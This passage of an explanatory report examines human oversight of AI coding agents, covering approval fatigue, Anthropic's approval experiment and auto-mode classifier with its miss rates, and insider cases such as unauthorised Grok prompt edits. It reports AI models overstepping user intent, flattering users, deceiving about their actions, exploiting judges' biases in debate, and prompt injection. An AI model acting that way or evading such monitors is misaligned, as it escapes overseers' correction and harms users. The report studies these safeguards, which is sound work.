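A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two reviewers agreed on 76% of actions and chance alone would produce 50%, κ would be 0.26/0.5, or 0.52. Turan's reviewers also scored 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. A language model played all three reviewers, so it is unknown how much real operators would disagree. If they disagree as much, some approvals that look careless will reflect differences of opinion about risk.

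### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge mainly studied how automation affects the operator's abilities. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average to handle it. But skills fade without use, and an experienced operator may have lost them after years of watching. Bainbridge called such results *ironies* because they are the opposite of what the designers expected.

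Operators also need to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor approving a command forty steps into a model's work gets no such preparation.

Even a skilled and well-informed operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. If an organisation uses the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person has no good basis for choosing which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Checking is already a practical problem with coding models, which can produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

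Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible vicious circle in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train models on those approvals, and the models learn to produce smooth explanations instead of sound work.

There is still little direct evidence that supervising AI agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own reports and on research into other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Bainbridge's argument was about industrial plants, but it depends only on the assumptions that unused skills fade and that supervisors do less of the work themselves. Both are probably true of a programmer who now mostly reviews a model's code.

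### What the EU asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary coding tool would usually fall outside that class. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the main provision, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

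- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

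According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, these postponed design duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover.

The Act addresses the right problems, but it does not specify how many dangerous outputs an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. Inspectors can test whether a stop button works far more easily than whether an operator would press it in time. Knowing about automation bias also may not be enough to resist it. Few people in Anthropic's experiment used their power to refuse when it mattered.

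### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic ran the experiment to help decide whether Claude Code should use *auto mode*, in which software approves most actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They approved or refused Claude's requests while working in an environment set up for the study.

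Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

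Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Trust in the tool and the rarity of danger may account for much of the rest, though the experiment can't separate their effects. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless Anthropic chose the timing of that command at random, the later group may have included more people who clicked through requests quickly.

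Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other two results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raised the total by only about half a percentage point.

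If the testers and the classifier had made their errors independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked only 6, and chance would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. Some of the commands that the classifier missed were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, so the two checks partly failed for the same reason.

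Even full independence would have raised the total to only about 90.5%. The bigger problem was that the testers blocked so few commands. Someone who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to 94.5%.

### How far to trust the result

The testers had little to lose, and a programmer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's tests, however, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, which Anthropic treated as harmless. This suggests that the classifier didn't score well by blocking indiscriminately.

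Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. But even if people working on their own projects blocked dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would block only about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate.

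Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

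These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Careful judges can still be swayed

Even a reviewer who reads every request carefully has to judge the reasons a model gives. Some researchers hope to make this easier through *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Each model has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the truth should be easier to defend than a falsehood.

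*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this hope with 369 people, who each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical techniques meant to exploit a common bias. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any single technique. Only 30% of judges could tell which side was using a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

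The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so these effects may be larger than usual. They also told the models to use the techniques, so it is unknown how often models would use them unprompted. Results from detective stories may not apply to technical questions. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of approval screens that rely on the model's own explanation of why an action is safe, because paying attention doesn't help a reviewer much if the explanation is persuasive but misleading.

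### Handing routine approvals to software

One response is to let software decide the routine cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of a classifier that does this. Harmless actions, such as reading files, went ahead without a check. For riskier actions, the classifier received the user's messages and the command but not Claude's explanations, so Claude couldn't use them to get an action approved.

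The classifier's quick first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the actions the first had blocked cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

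Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Software can also make the remaining human decisions easier. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. It will block about 9 dangerous commands and 40 safe ones. A person who reviews those 49 will have far fewer commands to read, and nearly one in five will be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. That should reduce fatigue and the effect of rarity. In practice, when auto mode blocks a command, it usually has Claude look for a safer method, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

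However, no person sees the one dangerous command in ten that automated screening misses. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, since an operator who has long relied on it will have stopped checking. The classifier in Anthropic's earlier account was itself a Claude model, so it may have shared blind spots with the model it was checking. People also get less practice at judging commands when they review fewer of them.

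Anthropic called the earlier version "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. But the experiment tested people in the middle of routine approvals, so it provides little evidence that this advice works. How well a careful reviewer handles a single important decision is still unknown.

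### Fewer and clearer decisions, with rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the job around the people who do it. Developers would set firm limits within which an agent can act without asking, and let people review related changes as a finished batch. Automated checks would cover whatever needs no judgement. Reviewers would sometimes have to record their own view before seeing the agent's. Deployers would enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Nobody would approve an action that benefits them. At the bank, for example, an operator would not approve a change by the model that finished the operator's own project.

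Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that an agent's abilities may change faster than people can adapt. They accept that better explanations would help, but note that users rarely read them closely and that explanations can be wrong. Their paper argues for these measures but does not test them.

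The most direct evidence is for making approval requests clearer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that are dangerous only because of earlier steps. For instance, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks permission to send it. Both the recipient and the file name look fine.

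Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests using one of four screens. These are the results for three of them:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| User's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

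Supervisors clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen gave them more information. The further drop when it also stated the consequence could be due to chance. The fullest screen took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds about 28 minutes a day for someone with 100 approvals. An employer would probably have to cut the number of requests before staff would accept this screen.

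Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers were not looking for something rare. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but research on rare targets would predict a higher refusal rate when unsafe requests are more common.

Planting errors might help supervisors catch dangerous actions that are rare. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they correctly detect one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of images. Adding images that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets. Further experiments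 suggested that planted targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones. So planted file deletions might help an operator spot real file deletions, but probably not a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

Other research is less encouraging about ways to help people notice rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having a second person screen the images. According to Becker and colleagues, studies disagree about whether a second searcher makes people less likely to miss targets because they are rare, so there is some doubt about the value of the EU's two-person rule.

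Planted errors have other drawbacks. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially made it fail more often. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking what reviewers catch is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve oversight.

To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general methods of diagnosis rather than fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A company that bought an AI system to save staff time may therefore have to use some of that time for training.

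Software and redesign can be combined, and Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks in their proposals. The bank could let a classifier handle routine commands and send its operator only a few consequential ones, such as deleting customer records, with a plain statement of what each would do. It could then plant some realistic errors and measure how many the operator catches. If the operator misses most of them, the bank should not count human approval as a separate layer of protection.

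## Why do well-meaning staff and users skip safeguards?

An operator who is tired of approval requests can also switch them off. If the employer requires them, switching them off is a violation in Reason's sense, but the operator means no harm and can often point to months without a problem. Staff at AI developers make similar choices when they shorten a test or release a model before its safety document is ready.

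### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described what engineers found after earlier flights, and how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, responded:

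| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review of the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damaged rings in two joints | Accepted, because the calculated worst case was 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed the first ring in several joints | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
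| April 1985 | One ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | A formal "launch constraint", which the project manager then waived for every later flight |

The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

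The engineers had a stronger case than they managed to show. All four earlier flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage. The managers missed this pattern because they compared only the flights with damage.

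Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she first assumed NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to their schedule, as the commission's report implied. She then checked the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. The commission had taken "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

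Vaughan found the same five steps in launch after launch. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers analysed it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, NASA judged the next damage against the damage it had already accepted, and no longer against the original design, which allowed no damage.

Budget cuts and a crowded schedule made such compromises feel normal, even to the engineers who later opposed the launch. The review system also hid how serious the problem was, because day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

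The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, arguing that the engineers' analysis had convinced them that flying was safe. But one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. Still, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine, and he complained that Vaughan's account made the engineers "sound like puppets".

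Vaughan explains the years of gradual acceptance better than she explains why such a clear warning had so little effect. If she is right about those years, punishing rule-breakers would probably not have saved the shuttle, because almost nobody thought they were breaking a rule.

### "It worked last time"

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025). Rehberger argues that language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker hides other instructions in the text a model reads (*prompt injection*). Companies nevertheless let models take actions with serious consequences. Because this usually goes well, he argues, companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and gradually become less careful or drop human oversight.

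A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, but the chance of disaster could have been as high as 12% per flight. If a coding model has issued 200 harmless commands, as many as one in 67 of its commands could be dangerous. The formula also holds only while conditions stay the same, and they change when somebody decides to attack.

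They can also change when a user gives an agent a bigger job. One user of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage email, came to trust it after it worked well in a trial. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to take no action without her approval. The agent had to condense much more email there, and it lost her instruction in the process.

Rehberger argues by analogy and did not study how any company made its decisions. NASA had one advantage over AI companies, because its engineers could see the damage when they inspected the recovered boosters. A company that doesn't read its agents' records may never learn of its near misses. Anthropic, for example, took months to discover that its models had broken into real systems.

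### Users who turn off the checks

Anthropic reported that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests already off. The 25% is better evidence of a habit, because the 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once.

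Nearly half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% have rules that allow, for instance, any Python program, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some of these users probably thought they were making a narrow exception. That would be a mistake rather than a violation, and a clear warning would help them more than a stricter policy.

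Many of the others broke no rule either, since Anthropic offers these settings. Turning off approval requests can be sensible, for example when a programmer runs the model on a disposable virtual machine that holds a copy of the project but has no passwords and no internet connection. The worst the model can do there is ruin the copy, so approving each command would waste time. Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without approval requests were isolated this way, so the share of reckless sessions may be well below 25%.

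*Agentic AI and Security* gives Willison's test for less clear cases. An agent is open to attack if it can reach sensitive data, reads content an outsider could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents an outsider from using the agent to steal data, though the agent could still delete the wrong files on its own. The programmer should also check that the connection is closed, since several AI developers wrongly assumed that theirs was.

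The risk of skipping permission checks also depends on the model. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against several coding tools. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19% for attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions.

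### OpenAI's flattering update

Developers can skip a safeguard by overruling it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model became more flattering. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

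Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

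OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against the company's published rules for its models, which include a section on sycophancy. But nobody seems to have broken a rule about releases, because no rule gave the testers' unease any formal weight. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem on the eve of the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that flying was unsafe. Users' satisfaction was also weak evidence, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

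The decision to release looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a company that cancelled every release that felt slightly wrong to someone would release very little. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user figures look good.

### Late documents and short tests

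Google had promised to publish safety information about its major new models. It normally does this in a *model card*, which describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish its card until mid-April. It told critics that the early version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But the public could already use the model, so by calling the release experimental, Google in effect decided when its promise applied.

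That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that a current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which could explain much of the time saved but doesn't address the complaint about thoroughness.

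More recently, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, have complained that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models that developers use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's own account supports them in at least one case, because it says the company ran its July 2026 tests without its chain-of-thought monitors.

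### Is competition to blame?

The usual explanation for such shortcuts is that developers are racing one another. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2024 complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

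This shows that the pressure exists, but not that it caused any particular shortcut. Insiders who speak to reporters or resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues. OpenAI blames the GPT-4o release on encouraging figures and a missing test and does not mention rivals, though a company might not volunteer that rivals influenced it. Better evidence would come from comparing how long developers test their models when a rival's launch is close and when it is not, but they publish too little about their schedules for outsiders to make that comparison.

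Developers can also resist the pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned debut, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, these researchers had poor test results to support their concerns.

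NASA's history also suggests that evidence can delay a launch despite pressure to go ahead. Challenger's last launch had already been postponed three times, and the booster engineers who opposed it had once obtained a two-month delay. The pressure came largely from a tight budget, so an organisation can start cutting corners even without a close competitor.

Permission requests interrupt programmers dozens or hundreds of times a day and nearly always concern something harmless. That is a more obvious reason for switching them off than the deadlines some programmers may face, and competition between AI developers explains little of this behaviour. Gusto, a software company, told Anthropic that fatigue with the requests had been pushing its engineers towards turning them off entirely.

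### Redesign or enforce?

If most users avoid a safeguard, it is probably more trouble than it seems to be worth. Stricter enforcement might make them keep approval requests on, but the approval experiment showed that people who see the requests still approve most dangerous commands. Anthropic instead redesigned the safeguard by making auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams, which gives them less reason to turn the checks off. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest exceptions, such as the one for any Python program, which would otherwise let commands run without the classifier checking them.

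Gusto reports that auto mode has blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions since mid-May. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to a company drive had failed. With the checks off, nothing would have stopped Claude from publishing it. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so users who want to take them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

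Redesigning a safeguard works best when the person who skips it would also suffer from the accident. A programmer doesn't want to lose a week's work and will usually accept protection that doesn't get in the way. But an AI developer that cuts testing benefits from an earlier launch, while much of the risk falls on other people, and making the tests more convenient only partly changes that. A fixed rule is more useful in that case, provided the developer can't avoid it by relabeling the release. For example, a rule could forbid public access to a new model, even one labeled experimental, until the developer has published its model card.

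## What have insiders done to AI companies and their models?

A malicious insider has the same kind of access as a programmer who turns off permission requests to help a project succeed, but uses it for something the organisation would never agree to. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and companies or prosecutors have accused other staff of bugging a meeting room, disrupting training and rewriting a chatbot's instructions. No public case shows an insider secretly altering the values of a leading model, but such a change would be hard to notice and a company would be embarrassed to admit it.

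### Four acts and what they do to safeguards

Insiders can steal secrets or model weights, sabotage research, change a model's behaviour without authority, or disclose wrongdoing. Sorting cases by act works better than sorting by motive, because people often dispute the motive long after they agree on what happened.

Theft harms safeguards most when the thief takes a model's weights, because the model can then be run without the developer's filters and monitoring. Stealing chip designs does not disable those safeguards, though it may help a less careful rival catch up. Sabotage can ruin a safety experiment as easily as a commercial one. An unauthorised change to a model's training or system prompt can remove a safeguard directly, because both serve as safeguards.

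Disclosing wrongdoing does not change the model, its filters or its monitors. The testers who complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's short o3 tests did not weaken those tests. They revealed some information about a safeguard that may have been failing, and outsiders can't press a company to fix a failure they don't know about. An employer may still treat a disclosure as a breach of contract, and the law protects some disclosures better than others. An employee can also go too far, for example by publishing a model's weights to prove that the company guarded them badly, which would expose a weakness but would also be theft.

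### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was also negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

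The Department of Justice announced Ding's arrest and indictment in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that.

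The seven theft convictions stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month, the US government imposed sanctions on his company, a Chinese investment firm and three of the firm's funds.

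Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software, including chip designs, that let Google's data centres train large AI models. They did not say that Ding took a model's weights. Google's limits on access and its checks on files leaving the network failed, but Ding did not disable anything that restrains a model's behaviour.

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding still worked at Google about 19 months after he began copying files. A more careful thief might have lasted longer or escaped notice, so the cases that reach court probably make insider thieves look less skilful than they are.

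Like Ding, Anthony Levandowski was a Google engineer convicted of trade secret theft. He had worked on the company's self-driving cars and pleaded guilty in 2020. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### The recorder behind OpenAI's television

Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint. OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The device had encrypted its contents, and the company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. The case has not yet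 gone to trial, and Alfozan is presumed innocent.

Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to use it, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed him nearby on about half a dozen occasions in September. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. The FBI says the new camera recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television in early October.

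ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that he had used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about meeting rooms and calendars. Before his arrest on 9 October, he also left a bag unattended with his identification and a second recorder inside. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

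Prosecutors later made wider allegations, saying that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI, since many confidential files contain neither code nor weights. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave for Saudi Arabia in October.

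However, he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which is a much narrower offense than spying for a foreign state. His lawyer's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

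A magistrate judge granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (凤凰网, 2026).

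If the allegations are true, Alfozan got past OpenAI's physical security, while the safeguards on its models kept working. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, concluded that AI companies should control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. But file permissions would not have stopped this recorder, because it was meant to record speech.

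### ByteDance and the intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for deliberately interfering with the training of AI models. The public heard about it in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted work on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

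ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal but called those figures seriously exaggerated. It said the intern had worked in its commercial technology team and had disrupted a research project, without affecting its commercial projects or large language models. It also informed his university and industry associations.

In November ByteDance sued Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It also said he had denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

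The published account comes mostly from ByteDance, which is suing Tian. If the court has ruled, the result has not been widely reported. The size of the claim is consistent with the company's statement that rumours overstated its losses. Tian's reputation as a researcher survived the dispute, though that has no bearing on whether he tampered with anything. In December, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best-paper award to an image-generation paper with Tian as first author.

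ByteDance said its limits on what an intern could alter had failed. It described no damage to safety training, filters or monitoring. But a person who can disrupt an image model's training for weeks could disrupt a safety experiment in the same way, and the researchers might draw a false conclusion from the results instead of suspecting a colleague.

Sabotage can also be hard to tell from an accident. The reversed sign at OpenAI in 2019, for example, was an accident. Investigators who find faulty code have to work out who changed it and whether that person knew what the change would do. They may be unable to answer either question if several people share an account or the records are poor.

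### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

The clearest cases of an unauthorised change involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

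On 14 May 2025, Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This had broken the company's policies and got round its review process for such changes. xAI promised to:

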